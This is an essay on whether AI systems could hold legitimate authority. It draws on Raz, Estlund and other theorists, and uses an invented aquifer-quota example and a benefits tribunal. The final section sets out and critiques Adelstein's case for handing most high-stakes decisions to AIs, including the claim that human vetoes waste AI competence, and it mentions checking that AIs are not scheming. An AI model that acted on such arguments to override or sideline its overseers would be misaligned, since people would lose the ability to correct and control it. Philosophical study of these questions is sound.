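# Whether advanced AI systems could hold legitimate authority

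## What it means to hold legitimate authority

Legitimate authority is a moral right to rule. Whoever holds it may give orders, issue rulings or make rules for others, and on most accounts those others have a duty to obey. Parliaments, courts and tax offices all claim it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what could give anyone this right, but have mostly assumed that its holder would be human. That assumption is worth examining because artificial intelligence (AI) systems already rank speech, filter applicants and sort claims, as Abiri (2026) notes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, and a government could in principle let a more capable system make binding public decisions without an official backing them.

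Large groups face problems, such as violence and war, that call for a coordinated response, but their members disagree about what that response should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) presents authority as a solution, in which somebody issues directives (orders, rulings or rules) that settle what everyone is to do. Some anarchists reply that people would solve these problems better without authority. Everyone else must still ask who may issue the directives, and on what conditions.

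### Power, obedience and the right to rule

Power over someone is, at a minimum, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes three ways of using it: making people's lives go better or worse, changing their options, and shaping what they believe and want. A gunman who demands a wallet changes his victim's options, since keeping the wallet now means risking being shot. The victim has a strong reason to hand it over but no duty to. A tax office also threatens penalties, but it claims that the taxpayer owes the money because the office, acting under the law, has demanded it. *A Few Words on Authority* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the notion of authority to mark this difference between a legal system and a gunman.

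De facto authority is the position of someone who claims a right to rule and whom people generally obey, whether or not the claim is sound. Suppose that a man in a reflective jacket stands at a junction after an accident and waves cars down a side street. Drivers follow his signals because they take him for a traffic officer. If he is one, he has legitimate authority over the junction. If he bought the jacket that morning, most people would say that he has only de facto authority, however smoothly the traffic flows. (Even this is open to argument. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception, authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have, and the impostor might qualify.)

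For Thomas Hobbes, any sovereign who protects the people is fully legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) finds no distinction in his thought between effective and legitimate authority. On this view, an AI that kept the peace would hold legitimate authority. Most theorists require more, since otherwise any usurper who kept order would gain a right to rule.

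The right to rule has parts, and an AI might conceivably have one without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to impose duties by issuing them, and a claim on others to respect the ruler's position. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour uses the power to impose duties. Driving at 60 on an empty road may have wronged nobody the day before, but now drivers have a duty not to do it. Most theorists add that the duty comes from the directive's source, not its content, so a limit of 50 would have bound drivers just as well. The power to impose duties is the contentious part. Someone could think it acceptable for a machine to run and enforce a system of traffic fines, and still deny that its directives put anyone under a duty.

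### Practical authority and expertise

A doctor who diagnoses appendicitis is what philosophers call a theoretical authority. She gives her patient a reason to believe something, but she has no right to order him into surgery. A practical authority is someone whose directives are reasons to act, such as a manager who sets the week's shifts. The shifts bind the staff even if they know more about the work than the manager does.

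Much of the appeal of AI in government lies in expertise, so it matters whether expertise can give rise to practical authority. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, doubt that it can. If your friend spends impulsively and likes risky investments, while you invest well, care about your friend and would make every decision fairly, you would manage your friend's money better, but you still have no right to manage it. Following Lazar, they separate the question of who may hold power from how the holder uses it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency bear on how someone uses power, but they don't explain why a particular magistrate, rather than a wiser passer-by, may set a defendant's bail.

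Stone and Mittelstadt allow that good ends can justify an exercise of power by someone with no right to it. Apartheid South Africa was an illegitimate regime, but it was still right that somebody enforced the law against murder there. The example of the friend shows only that being better at deciding is not always enough to give someone legitimate authority. People have a strong claim to run their own finances, so by default nobody else decides for them. But someone other than the claimant has to settle a disputed benefit claim, and competence might count for more in choosing who.

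### What public acceptance can show

Social scientists often use "legitimate" in a different sense. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. Abiri follows this tradition, using the word for a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. This sense helps explain why people comply, but people can believe that power is rightful when it isn't. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is claiming that it is wrongful, which could be true even if most people approve of it. Stone and Mittelstadt find that much of the research on automated decision systems measures belief and then draws conclusions about right.

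Opinion can also be badly wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. The public misjudged these companies' conduct, not their right to rule, so the parallel is loose. But Stone and Mittelstadt give three reasons to expect worse mistakes about automated systems: people stop questioning an institution they deal with every day, computation looks objective, and companies often keep the workings of their systems secret, which leaves the public little to judge by.

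If nine in ten claimants told a survey that they were happy for an AI to decide benefit appeals, that would be evidence of their opinion, but it would not settle whether the AI had a right to decide. Their approval would matter in practice, because a public body that people reject will struggle to function, and it might be a rough sign that the system was doing something right. But it would not amount to consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. Claimants who have nowhere else to appeal do not consent just by using the system. A vote differs from a survey because under some constitutions it confers an office, but the authority then comes from the rules that give the vote this effect, not from the winner's popularity. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) also distinguishes whether an AI could have authority over a person from whether people will believe or act as if it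 does.

### Three roles for an AI on a benefits tribunal

A tribunal that hears appeals about disability benefits can order the welfare department to pay a claimant, or order a claimant to return money that the department should not have paid. If it orders a claimant to repay £2,000, the source of its right to demand the money depends on the role AI plays in the tribunal.

If the AI is an instrument, it reads the medical file, summarises the evidence and drafts a ruling, and a human judge decides and signs. The claimant must repay because the judge, acting under a statute, has ordered it. The AI has the standing of a calculator or a medical textbook, so nobody needs to ask whether it has a right to rule. Welfare offices already use automated tools, sometimes badly. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged around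 200,000 legitimate claims. The public criticised the department, which paused parts of the system.

Delegated authority covers the decisions that a system may make on behalf of a person or organisation. Suppose the statute lets the tribunal's president appoint a delegate, and the president allows the AI to decide every appeal worth less than £5,000. The AI's orders then take effect without a signature. The claimant must repay because the president had the power to delegate and the AI stayed within its limits. The AI's authority still depends on the president, who can narrow those limits, reopen the case or end the arrangement at any time.

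An AI with authority in its own right would not be using power delegated by an official. A president who thought the £2,000 order mistaken would have no more right to set it aside than the claimant has to ignore it. The AI's authority need not be unlimited or permanent, much as a human judge's is not. A minister cannot take a case back from a judge, but the law limits what judges may decide and usually provides some way to remove them. The claimant would, however, be owed a new kind of explanation. It would have to rest on the AI's own standing, such as how well it judges, how it came to the post or whom it answers to, and not on an official's decision to delegate a power to it.

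Someone can hold one of these formal roles without having actual control. A judge who has ninety AI drafts to sign before lunch is still formally the decision-maker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse for approval to be meaningful. *Meaningful human control* (2021) says an agent's authority should not exceed its ability, and its responsibility should not exceed its authority. The judge's authority exceeds her ability because she has the final say over rulings she has no real ability to check.

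In that tribunal the AI may already have power over claimants. By Lazar's rough test, a system very likely has power over a person if it can affect that person substantially, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. The test requires much less than moral agency, which is the capacity to grasp moral reasons, act on them and be responsible for what one does. Lazar thinks that dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude pass fairly clearly. Lazar's companion essay, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), is more cautious, and treats a person's relations with a bot as so far reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy it. Whichever view is right, an AI that had quietly taken over the judge's work would have gained power. If it also claimed a right to decide and claimants generally obeyed, it would have de facto authority, but neither the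 power nor the de facto authority would give it that right.

### The human requirement and three ways to read it

Many people think that a human must make binding public decisions. The precise form of this view, the human requirement, is that only a human being, or a body made up of human beings, can hold legitimate authority. Parliaments, juries and ordinary tribunals can therefore hold it. The requirement allows the use of AI as an instrument but rules out an AI tribunal with authority in its own right. Its defenders could disagree about delegation. If a president delegated power to an AI system, some might say that the system's orders are really the president's. Others might say that nobody can lend a power to bind people to something that could never have held it.

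People who accept the requirement may mean different things by it. On the conceptual reading, a non-human command could not be authoritative, just as a bachelor could not be married. The words "repay £2,000" on the AI's screen would be no more an order than the same words formed by chance in spilt coffee. Raz holds that an authoritative directive must express someone's view about what ought to be done, which might support this reading. A 2010 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports calls this condition the agency prerequisite. Raz was arguing about the nature of law, not about machines. His condition would exclude a system that had no views, but it does not by itself require that the "someone" be human.

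Himma (2024) sets a stricter standard in *The Nature of Authority*. Only beings who are aware of themselves and others, can communicate, and reason competently can hold practical authority, and competent practical reasoning requires them to feel that some outcomes are better than others. An AI that simulated caring but had no feelings would not qualify, however good its rulings. But Himma's requirements are all capacities, and none of them is being human. Himma also takes the concept of authority to depend on how people use the word, so a change in usage could change the concept. Religious believers, moreover, have always found the idea of commands from God, who is not human, intelligible. The conceptual arguments therefore seem much stronger as reasons to exclude things without minds than as reasons to exclude everything that is not human.

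The moral reading grants that a non-human could issue a command of the right kind to be authoritative, but holds that humans should never accept it. The objection is to the relationship, so it would apply even if the AI judged wisely and had every capacity of a good human judge. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) comes close to this view. It argues that moral duties depend on an authority that the parties share, so that each could either owe the duty or be owed it. On its account, sharing that authority requires basic qualities in common, and among humans the basic quality is being human, so AI can never share it. The weak point is the move from common qualities to common species. Two parties may be able to trade places because each can owe things and be wronged, and it takes a further argument to show that only humans could ever do both.

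On the proxy reading, being human matters only because it usually goes with something else, such as understanding, moral agency, accountability or membership of a political community. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* raises the possibility that authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. *Meaningful human control* reserves responsibility for humans but treats ability and authority as things that both humans and AI agents can have, though by "authority" it means control over a system, which is far less than a right to rule. Anyone who would keep an AI off the tribunal because it cannot be responsible is treating responsibility as the requirement, rather than being human. The objection would no longer apply if an AI became capable of responsibility, whereas on the moral reading no improvement in the AI could remove the objection.

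In ordinary life, being human and having these capacities nearly always go together, so the readings are easy to confuse. We can separate them by considering cases where one is present without the other. To test whether understanding matters, for example, we can compare a human tribunal member who signs rulings in a language she cannot read with a non-human colleague who understands every file. If her rulings lack authority and the colleague's could have it, understanding is what matters. If neither's could have it, humanity might be a further condition, or the colleague might lack some other capacity, such as accountability. We would then have to add that capacity to the example and ask again. The moral reading gains support only if the objection remains after the colleague has everything else that a good judge has. To distinguish it from the conceptual reading, we can ask whether the colleague's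 order fails to be an order at all or is an order that people ought to refuse. A gut reaction to such a case is only an opinion, so it needs an argument to support it.

There are five competing views of legitimate authority. On one, an AI has authority when it helps people act on their own reasons. On another, AI should rule if it would rule better. The other three are that only an accountable person can give binding orders, that those who govern must act in the name of a people, and that only humans should govern humans. The views differ on whether an AI could be a moral agent, whether anyone could hold it to account, and whether people could tell that it had earned authority.

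## The view that an AI has authority when it helps people act on their own reasons

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that no state could have a right to anyone's obedience. In his view, people have a duty to act on their own judgement of right and wrong, and someone who obeys an order just because it is an order fails in that duty. Joseph Raz's service conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as an answer to Wolff, starts from the idea that obedience can itself be a sensible use of judgement. A pilot in cloud who trusts the altimeter over her own sense of height is using her judgement, because she recognises that she will land better by following the instrument. Raz thinks that directives can help people in a similar way, and that this can give authority to whoever issues them.

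In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz concedes that the account is thin and relies on very few ideas. None of those ideas is obviously about human beings, so the account offers the most direct way to argue that an AI could have legitimate authority. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (2019), Cyr already used it as a framework for thinking about AI in government.

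### The parts of the theory

Suppose two business partners disagree over how to divide their stock and take the dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base the decision on what each partner put in and what they agreed at the start. These reasons applied to the partners before the arbitrator became involved. Raz's dependence thesis holds more generally that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, stresses that the thesis is about how authorities ought to use their powers; actual authorities may not use them that way. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that Raz also treats reasons as facts. A partner can therefore have reason to hand over half the stock while believing that he has none.

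According to the normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that apply to you by accepting their directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by working from the reasons yourself. The word "normal" comes from a comparison with advice. Sparing a friend's feelings may be a good reason to take her advice, but the normal reason for taking advice is that it is likely to be sound. On Kirby's account of Raz, consent can make a regime legitimate if it only just falls short, but not if it is a bad one. Getting people to consent to an AI's rulings would therefore do little for its authority if the rulings were poor.

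According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive from someone with authority replaces some of the reasons that people would otherwise have weighed. If the losing partner asks whether the ruling was correct before deciding whether to comply, he is treating it as advice. A binding ruling gives him a reason to hand over the stock and also a reason not to act on certain considerations against doing so. The exclusion has limits. A manager's instruction may rule out refusing a task because another would be more efficient, but leave an employee free to refuse because the task is dangerous.

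The last part, the independence condition, excludes authority from matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Kirby connects this to autonomy, arguing that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing their projects and relationships, so a good choice somebody else made for them can be worth less than a poorer one of their own.

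Raz's normal justification thesis refers to one "person" having authority over another, but the word does not seem to restrict the thesis to humans. The test compares how well the subject does with and without the directives, and Raz applies it to states and legal systems as readily as to individuals. States consist of human beings, but the comparison does not depend on what they consist of. The other conditions concern a directive's basis, effect and subject matter. An argument that the service conception excludes AI would therefore need some other basis.

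### A hundred farmers and one aquifer

In an invented example, a hundred farmers draw water from an aquifer that can yield 1,000 units a season. They have equal land and equal needs, so each has reason to take 10 units. If they took more, they would run the aquifer down, and if they took less, they would lose crops for no benefit. Because nobody can see underground, farmers who rely on their own wells and on guesses about their neighbours miss the right figure by 3 units on average. An AI with sensors across the whole basin issues a quota each season for how much each farmer should draw. Farmers who follow the quotas miss by 1 unit on average.

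If every error were on the high side, the farmers would draw 1,300 units by themselves and 1,100 with the AI. A single farmer who took 13 would barely affect the water level, so one could ask why she has any reason to stop at 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of negligible contributions. One answer is that taking more than her share would be unfair, because the others are limiting themselves to protect the water. The example needs some answer of this kind because the service conception only describes when an authority would help people act on reasons they already have.

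Given that reason, the AI passes the normal justification test for an ordinary farmer. The quotas rest on water levels and crop needs, which satisfies the dependence thesis, and choosing how many units to pump is not normally a way of making one's life one's own. So the quota binds her even in a season when it is wrong. Suppose the quota is 9 and her own estimate of 10 is right. She should still take 9, because she cannot know that this is one of her good seasons. If she followed the quota only when she agreed with it, she would always take her own estimate and go back to missing by 3.

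She might give some weight to both her own estimate and the quota. Assume that her errors and the AI's are unrelated, and that each set follows a bell curve around the right figure. If she splits the difference, she will miss by about 1.6 on average, which is worse than following the quota. If she gives her own estimate a tenth of the weight, she will miss by about 0.95, which is slightly better than following the quota. Complete deference is therefore not quite the most accurate policy. Raz allows something similar in the case of a financial expert who makes the right decision about selling shares in 20 percent more cases than an amateur does. Letting the expert's advice tip the balance will sometimes improve the amateur's record. But the farmer's gain is tiny, and she has to know both error rates to get it. If she gives her own estimate more than a fifth of the weight, she does worse than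 if she had obeyed, and people who overrate themselves will easily give it more than that.

Rare but serious mistakes are a bigger difficulty for Raz. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that a habit of obeying, which people can drop when something looks wrong, is likely to have better results than treating directives as excluding other reasons. Suppose that one season in fifty a sensor breaks and the AI issues a quota of 60. A farmer who always followed the quota would miss by almost 2 on average, while one who obeyed by habit but used her own estimate when the quota was absurd would miss by 1.04. Since Raz justifies authority by how well people do under it, this looks like an argument against pre-emption from his own premises.

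Raz's pre-emption thesis allows exceptions. Martin (2023) notes in *Raz's appeal to law's authority* that these cover cases where there is good reason to think the authority has been negligent, or where new information has come to light. A quota of 60 would surely qualify. With that exception, the two farmers behave almost identically, and the disagreement is mostly about how to describe what they do in an ordinary season. Neither approach helps with an AI whose serious errors look just like its good rulings, because the farmer would not know when to stop obeying.

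### Which farmers, and on which matters

One of the hundred farmers used to be a hydrologist, and on her own she misses the right amount by an average of only 0.5. Following the quotas would double that error, so on grounds of accuracy the AI has no authority over how much she draws. She still has reason to take 10, so she isn't free to take whatever she likes. The AI still has the same authority over the other ninety-nine.

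She could still have reasons to follow the quota. Her neighbours might treat her exemption as permission to trust their own guesses, or an inspector might only be able to spot cheating if everyone draws the same amount. Obeying might then be the best way for her to act on all of her reasons, including those that concern her neighbours. She also has to be right about her own record, and in a district of a hundred farmers, more than one will believe that they are the expert.

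On this theory, authority therefore covers only some people on some matters. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that a state claims that its laws pre-empt all of its citizens' other reasons unless the law provides otherwise. Under the service conception, a state that claims this much will usually have less authority than it claims, and more over some citizens than over others. An AI's authority would also vary by person and by matter, and a statute that made its quotas legally binding on everyone would not by itself change that. Whether an AI could have a right to govern a whole society is a larger question, discussed under the view that AI should rule if it would rule better.

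Suppose the same AI is also good at predicting marriages. Eight in ten of the couples it matches are happy, against five in ten of those who choose for themselves (these numbers are also invented). Under the independence condition, these results don't give the AI authority over whom the farmers marry, though it can still offer advice. Part of the value of a marriage is that two people chose each other, and a couple who married on instructions would lose some of that value even if the instructions were good. The condition applies to humans too, so a village matchmaker with the same record would have no more authority than the AI.

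A defender of the human requirement might extend this to the water. Perhaps it matters that the farmers settle their shares among themselves, even if they do it less well. Suppose they vote each season and the quotas they choose miss by 2. On a simple reading of the service conception, the AI should still prevail, and the fairness of the vote is irrelevant. Rondel objects more generally that Raz's theory bases the value of democracy on the soundness of its decisions and leaves no room for the moral quality of the procedure. A Razian could answer that the farmers have reason to want a say. Kirby states the independence condition in terms of deciding for oneself, so this answer would stretch it to cover deciding together. Even then, it would not yield a human requirement, because if the farmers' interest in deciding together defeats the AI's quotas, it would also defeat equally good quotas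 from a human water commissioner they had no part in choosing.

### What Raz requires of whoever holds authority

So far the AI has needed little more than a good record. Raz's work on the nature of law adds conditions on what kind of thing can have authority at all. One is that people must be able to tell what a directive requires without reopening the reasons it was supposed to settle. A quota of 9 units meets this condition, but an instruction to "take your fair share" does not, because the farmers would have to work out what a fair share was, which is what they wanted the quota to spare them. An AI can meet the condition by giving a single number. A system that worked like a chatbot, however, might answer 9 when one farmer asked and 11 when another did. If the farmers then chose between the answers on their merits, they would be relying on their own judgement again, so they would need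 a rule, such as that the first published figure stands.

The other condition is the agency prerequisite. A directive meets it if it expresses someone's view of what its subjects ought to do, or if somebody presents it as expressing such a view. This is required because an authority weighs people's reasons on their behalf, and if nobody has weighed those reasons, people have no judgement to defer to. In a passage that Rondel quotes, Raz writes that an authority is legitimate only if its "honest belief" is a reliable guide to the right action in the long run. Kirby's version of the dependence thesis similarly requires commands to come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the relevant reasons.

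Human institutions rely on the second half of the agency prerequisite, which concerns how somebody presents the directive. For example, half the members of a water committee might want a quota of 8 and the other half a quota of 12, so they settle on 10, which no member thinks is right. The committee still presents 10 as the amount farmers ought to draw, and that is enough to make the quota the kind of thing that can have authority. It would be odd to require an AI's directives to match its inner states more closely than a committee's can.

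The farmers' beliefs about the AI can't settle whether it meets these conditions. Raz argued that a legal system must be capable of having authority because officials or citizens sincerely claim or believe that it does. Martin objects that sincere people make conceptual mistakes. Someone can sincerely believe that a spider is an insect, but that doesn't make it possible for a spider to be one. Even if all hundred farmers regarded the AI as their rightful ruler in matters of water, it might still be incapable of having legitimate authority.

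### A lottery machine with the same record

The farmers could instead use a drum containing balls marked 9 and 11. Each season it would drop one ball, and every farmer would draw that many units. The drum would miss the right figure by exactly 1 every time, so the farmers would do as well with it as with the AI, and much better than on their own. Yet hardly anyone would say the drum had a right to rule. If the AI has authority, it must be because it differs from the drum in something other than its record.

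The drum and the AI differ in how they respond to changing conditions. Suppose a drought cuts the yield to 600 units, so that each farmer now has reason to take 6. The drum still drops 9 or 11, which is 3 or 5 too many. The AI detects the falling water levels and issues a quota of 5 or 7. Its quotas depend on the farmers' reasons, as the dependence thesis requires. The drum's numbers never depended on those reasons, and its earlier success was due to luck or to the numbers someone chose to mark on the balls.

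However, a system can respond to the facts without having a view. A spreadsheet that divided the measured yield by a hundred would also adjust to the drought, but it has no opinion about what farmers should do, and neither does the pilot's altimeter. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz compares following an authority to relying on technical devices, to show that people keep their self-reliance in both cases. The comparison is a little awkward for him, because the pilot would be foolish to ignore the altimeter, but it hasn't ordered her to do anything and she owes it no obedience. The agency prerequisite stops the service conception from giving authority to instruments.

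An AI might count as having a view if it keeps track of what the farmers need and why, weighs an orchard that will die without water against a field that would merely yield less, sets its quotas because of that comparison, and would change them in response to a good argument. A sufficiently capable AI could plausibly do this, unlike the spreadsheet. But a view about what people ought to do is partly a moral judgement, and some will say that having one requires understanding moral reasons, such as why it matters that farmers don't ruin each other. Raz's condition doesn't settle whether this more demanding standard is right, because he had legislators and judges in mind, and nobody doubted that they could have views. Both standards require a capacity that an AI might lack, which favours the proxy reading of the human requirement over the other two.

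Could people supply the missing view by agreeing to follow the machine? Leiter Reports discusses a similar puzzle about law, raised by a student, Lisa Christensen Gee. Suppose officials adopt a practice of treating certain moral principles as legally binding. The practice expresses their view about how to identify the law, but a particular principle might become law this way without expressing anyone's view about what people ought to do. The post concludes that such a principle would still fail Raz's condition, even though the officials' practice meets it.

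The same reasoning applies if the farmers' association votes to follow the drum. The association thinks farmers should draw whatever number comes up, but nobody thinks they should draw 9 in particular. Any authority belongs to the association, which uses the drum as its instrument. An AI without views would be in the same position, even if it coped with a drought much better than the drum did. The farmers could have excellent reasons to adopt its quotas, but it would not have authority in its own right.

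### Whether usefulness can give anyone a right to rule

Even if the AI has reliable views, being useful may not give it authority. In *The Role of Authority* (2011), the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz reads Raz as giving an account of the role that authority plays in people's lives. Hershovitz doubts that authority has one characteristic role, and argues that even if it did, being able to play that role would not establish that anyone had authority. He would look instead at roles that people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and ask whether the practices that contain those roles are justified. A cook has to follow the chef's orders because of how the kitchen works, so a diner can't walk in and give binding orders just because they cook better than the chef.

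In the aquifer case, the diner's counterpart might be a foreign software company that trains a model on satellite data and posts quotas for the basin on a website, though nobody asked for them. The quotas miss by 1. If a good record were enough, the farmers would have a duty to obey a website they had never heard of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to theories that base authority on the good a state does. Amnesty International could do a great deal for human rights with your money, but this does not entitle it to demand dues from you if you have not joined.

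A Razian can reply that practices matter because they affect who is able to help. If the cooks obeyed the diner as well as the chef, they would get conflicting orders and make a worse dinner, so obeying the diner wouldn't help them. Similarly, if the website posts 11 in a season when the basin's own AI has set a quota of 9, some farmers will follow one and some the other, and those who see their neighbours drawing more may stop holding back. They will all do better to stick with the source that most of them already follow. The outsider therefore fails the normal justification test, and no separate theory of roles is needed. A Razian can also object to Hershovitz that a practice itself needs a justification, which will often be that people are better off for having it. If a family of hereditary water masters set quotas that were off by 6, the age of the custom would not oblige anyone to follow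 them.

This works when people need to coordinate, but not every case is like that. Imagine a farmer with a separate well that nobody else uses. She would miss the right amount by 3 on her own and by 1 if she treated the website's figures as binding. Her pumping rate isn't an important part of shaping her own life, so the independence condition is unlikely to help. Either she has a duty to obey the website, which is hard to believe, or the website gives her very good advice and something more would have to turn it into authority. Raz accepts that passing the normal justification test is not always sufficient, and this case suggests that the independence condition can't supply everything that is missing. (The gap between having good reason to obey someone and owing them obedience is also the starting point of Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz.)

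Hershovitz's argument makes it harder for an AI to hold authority but doesn't rule it out. In *The Authority of Law* (2011), he suggests that the point of authority may be to create relationships of accountability, rather than to help people conform to reason. Whether an AI could take part in such relationships is disputed, but his argument doesn't limit the relevant practices to those that exist now. The farmers could create the office of water master, with a fixed term, a complaints procedure and a way to remove the holder, and appoint the basin's AI. The AI's record would then be part of the case for appointing it, while the foreign website, with an equally good record, would still have no right to anyone's obedience.

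## The view that AI should rule if it would rule better

A water master needs authority over wells, whereas a government sets taxes, punishes criminals, fights wars and claims authority over everyone in its territory. On Raz's theory, an AI could earn authority this broad only one matter and one group of people at a time. An argument that goes back to Plato would grant it all at once, on the grounds that those who know better how to run a society should run it. Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, calls rule by those most likely to make correct decisions "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge. The idea doesn't require these rulers to be human.

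### What an AI adds to the case for epistocracy

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) is an attack on epistocracy, but it sets out the case for it in steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone reached the decision.
2. A few people know those standards better than the rest do.
3. Their better knowledge warrants their having political authority over the rest.
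4. So those few should rule.

Anyone who thinks slavery would be unjust even if a parliament had voted for it already accepts the first premise. The second requires only that some people judge such questions better than others, without being infallible, and most people believe that. Estlund accepts both premises but rejects the third.

An AI could make the second premise much stronger. Human experts usually know only one or two fields well and disagree about the rest. In *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI*, Lechterman (2023) imagines the Algocrat, a superintelligent system trained on all recorded human knowledge that promotes justice and the common good far better than any democracy could. It might also be more trustworthy than a human elite. Estlund assumes for simplicity that those who know best are about as well-intentioned as the typical citizen, but the history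 of ruling classes gives plenty of reason to doubt this. Lechterman notes that chatbots are hard to bribe, and they also have no relatives to give jobs to. But their training data and programming may favour some people's interests over others', so the Algocrat would be impartial only if its makers had made it so.

An AI would also have to beat the whole electorate, which is harder than beating the average voter. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, illustrates this with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in the eighteenth century. If more than 2,633 voters each have a 52 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and they decide independently, the majority will be right more often than a despot who is right 98 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, about 6,000 such voters would match an AI that was right 99.9 percent of the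 time, and an electorate of millions would hardly ever be wrong.

Real electorates are not like this. If the average voter had a 48 percent chance of being right, a majority of 2,633 voters would be wrong 98 percent of the time. Voters who take their opinions from the same broadcast aren't independent either. The case for an AI ruler therefore depends on voters making mistakes in the same direction. Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that Americans underrate the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and are too gloomy about the economy. Caplan measured these errors largely against what economists believe, so his finding is only as reliable as their judgement. Independence matters for AIs too, because agreement among a thousand copies of one model is roughly as much evidence as one copy's opinion.

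Philosophers commonly defend democracy by its results, or as a way to settle disagreements about who is most competent to rule. An AI like the Algocrat might someday do better on both counts. Lechterman concludes in *The Perfect Politician* (2024) that democracy may then become obsolete on leading theories, and that anyone who finds this troubling should look for a stronger defence of democracy.

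He seems right about results. If democracy is a tool for making good decisions, there is no reason to keep it once a better tool exists. But an AI's competence doesn't by itself settle disagreements about who is competent, and two rival companies with rival Algocrats could start those disagreements again. Estlund's theory also doesn't rest democracy's authority on its being the most accurate method. He thinks democracy is the most accurate of the generally acceptable methods, and he allows that there may be better methods that are not generally acceptable. On his theory, the Algocrat would make democracy obsolete only if it became acceptable as well as wise. He doesn't rule that out, since he says his test leaves open whether some undemocratic arrangement could pass it.

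### Adelstein's proposal to hand over high-stakes decisions

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He gives three reasons. First, there is less of a limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could be, because developers can aim to make AIs good, whereas humans did not evolve to be good. (He thinks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is not coherent enough to be president, but he suspects that he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.) Second, he expects AIs to become much more competent than people at hard problems, such as how to divide up the resources of space without wasting them on competition. Third, AIs would be fast, and if AI progress becomes very rapid, some threats may call for a response sooner than any human could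 decide on one.

Adelstein thinks a compromise in which AIs advise and humans decide would waste much of the benefit, and compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also expects people to reject the advice they most need. Past societies accepted slavery and torture, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. He expects that most people would ignore an AI that told them the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency. Because he suspects that our values contain such mistakes, he wants AIs that do moral philosophy and change their minds when the arguments are good, rather than AIs that faithfully preserve the values of the 2020s.

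The chess comparison relies on a shared goal, which politics often lacks. Everyone at the board agrees what counts as winning, and the amateur wants Carlsen's side to win. A voter who rejects the AI's advice about wild animals may be mistaken, or may not share its aim. Adelstein argues that if there are no moral truths to discover, the AI should work out a compromise, weighting each moral theory by how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. But an AI that did this would be acting more as an arbitrator than as an expert, and people would want to know why they should accept its estimate of what they would think if they were wiser.

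Adelstein does not propose to hand over power to today's systems. He sets six conditions:

- Alignment: there should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from how they behave when they could get away with something or from research into their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they should care about finding moral truths and be good at it. He suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better than the best humans.
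- No lock-in: they should remain willing to revise their values.
- Coherence: their preferences should be stable, and should change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they should be clever enough for whatever they are to decide, and immensely cleverer than people before they decide most things.
- Testing: they should first do well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising on major decisions.

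The objection that current AIs are unreliable is therefore compatible with his view. The evidence about alignment bears on whether people could tell that the six conditions held. Even if they could, the conditions concern only how good the AI is and how well it has done. None of them requires that the people it will govern agree to its rule, that it hold an office, or that it answer to anyone. Meeting the conditions would give people reason to expect its rule to go well, but would not be enough to show that disobeying it was wrong.

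Adelstein considers the worry that handing power to AIs would disenfranchise humans. He replies that it might reduce disenfranchisement overall, because he expects nearly all future beings with feelings to be digital and thinks that humans left in charge might ignore these beings' interests completely. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Finally, he doubts that having a say matters much in itself. He argues that people already elect representatives to decide for them, that they don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments scientists develop.

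The comparisons with present practice are weaker than they look. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and parents' authority ends when children grow up. Scientists may choose which cancer drug to develop, but they have no right to order anyone to take it. The argument from numbers is more serious, though it depends on digital minds having feelings and on AIs treating them better than humans would. The deal is the most interesting reply because it concedes so much. If humans kept the solar system, the AIs would not rule them on most matters, and the question of whether humans must obey would largely disappear.

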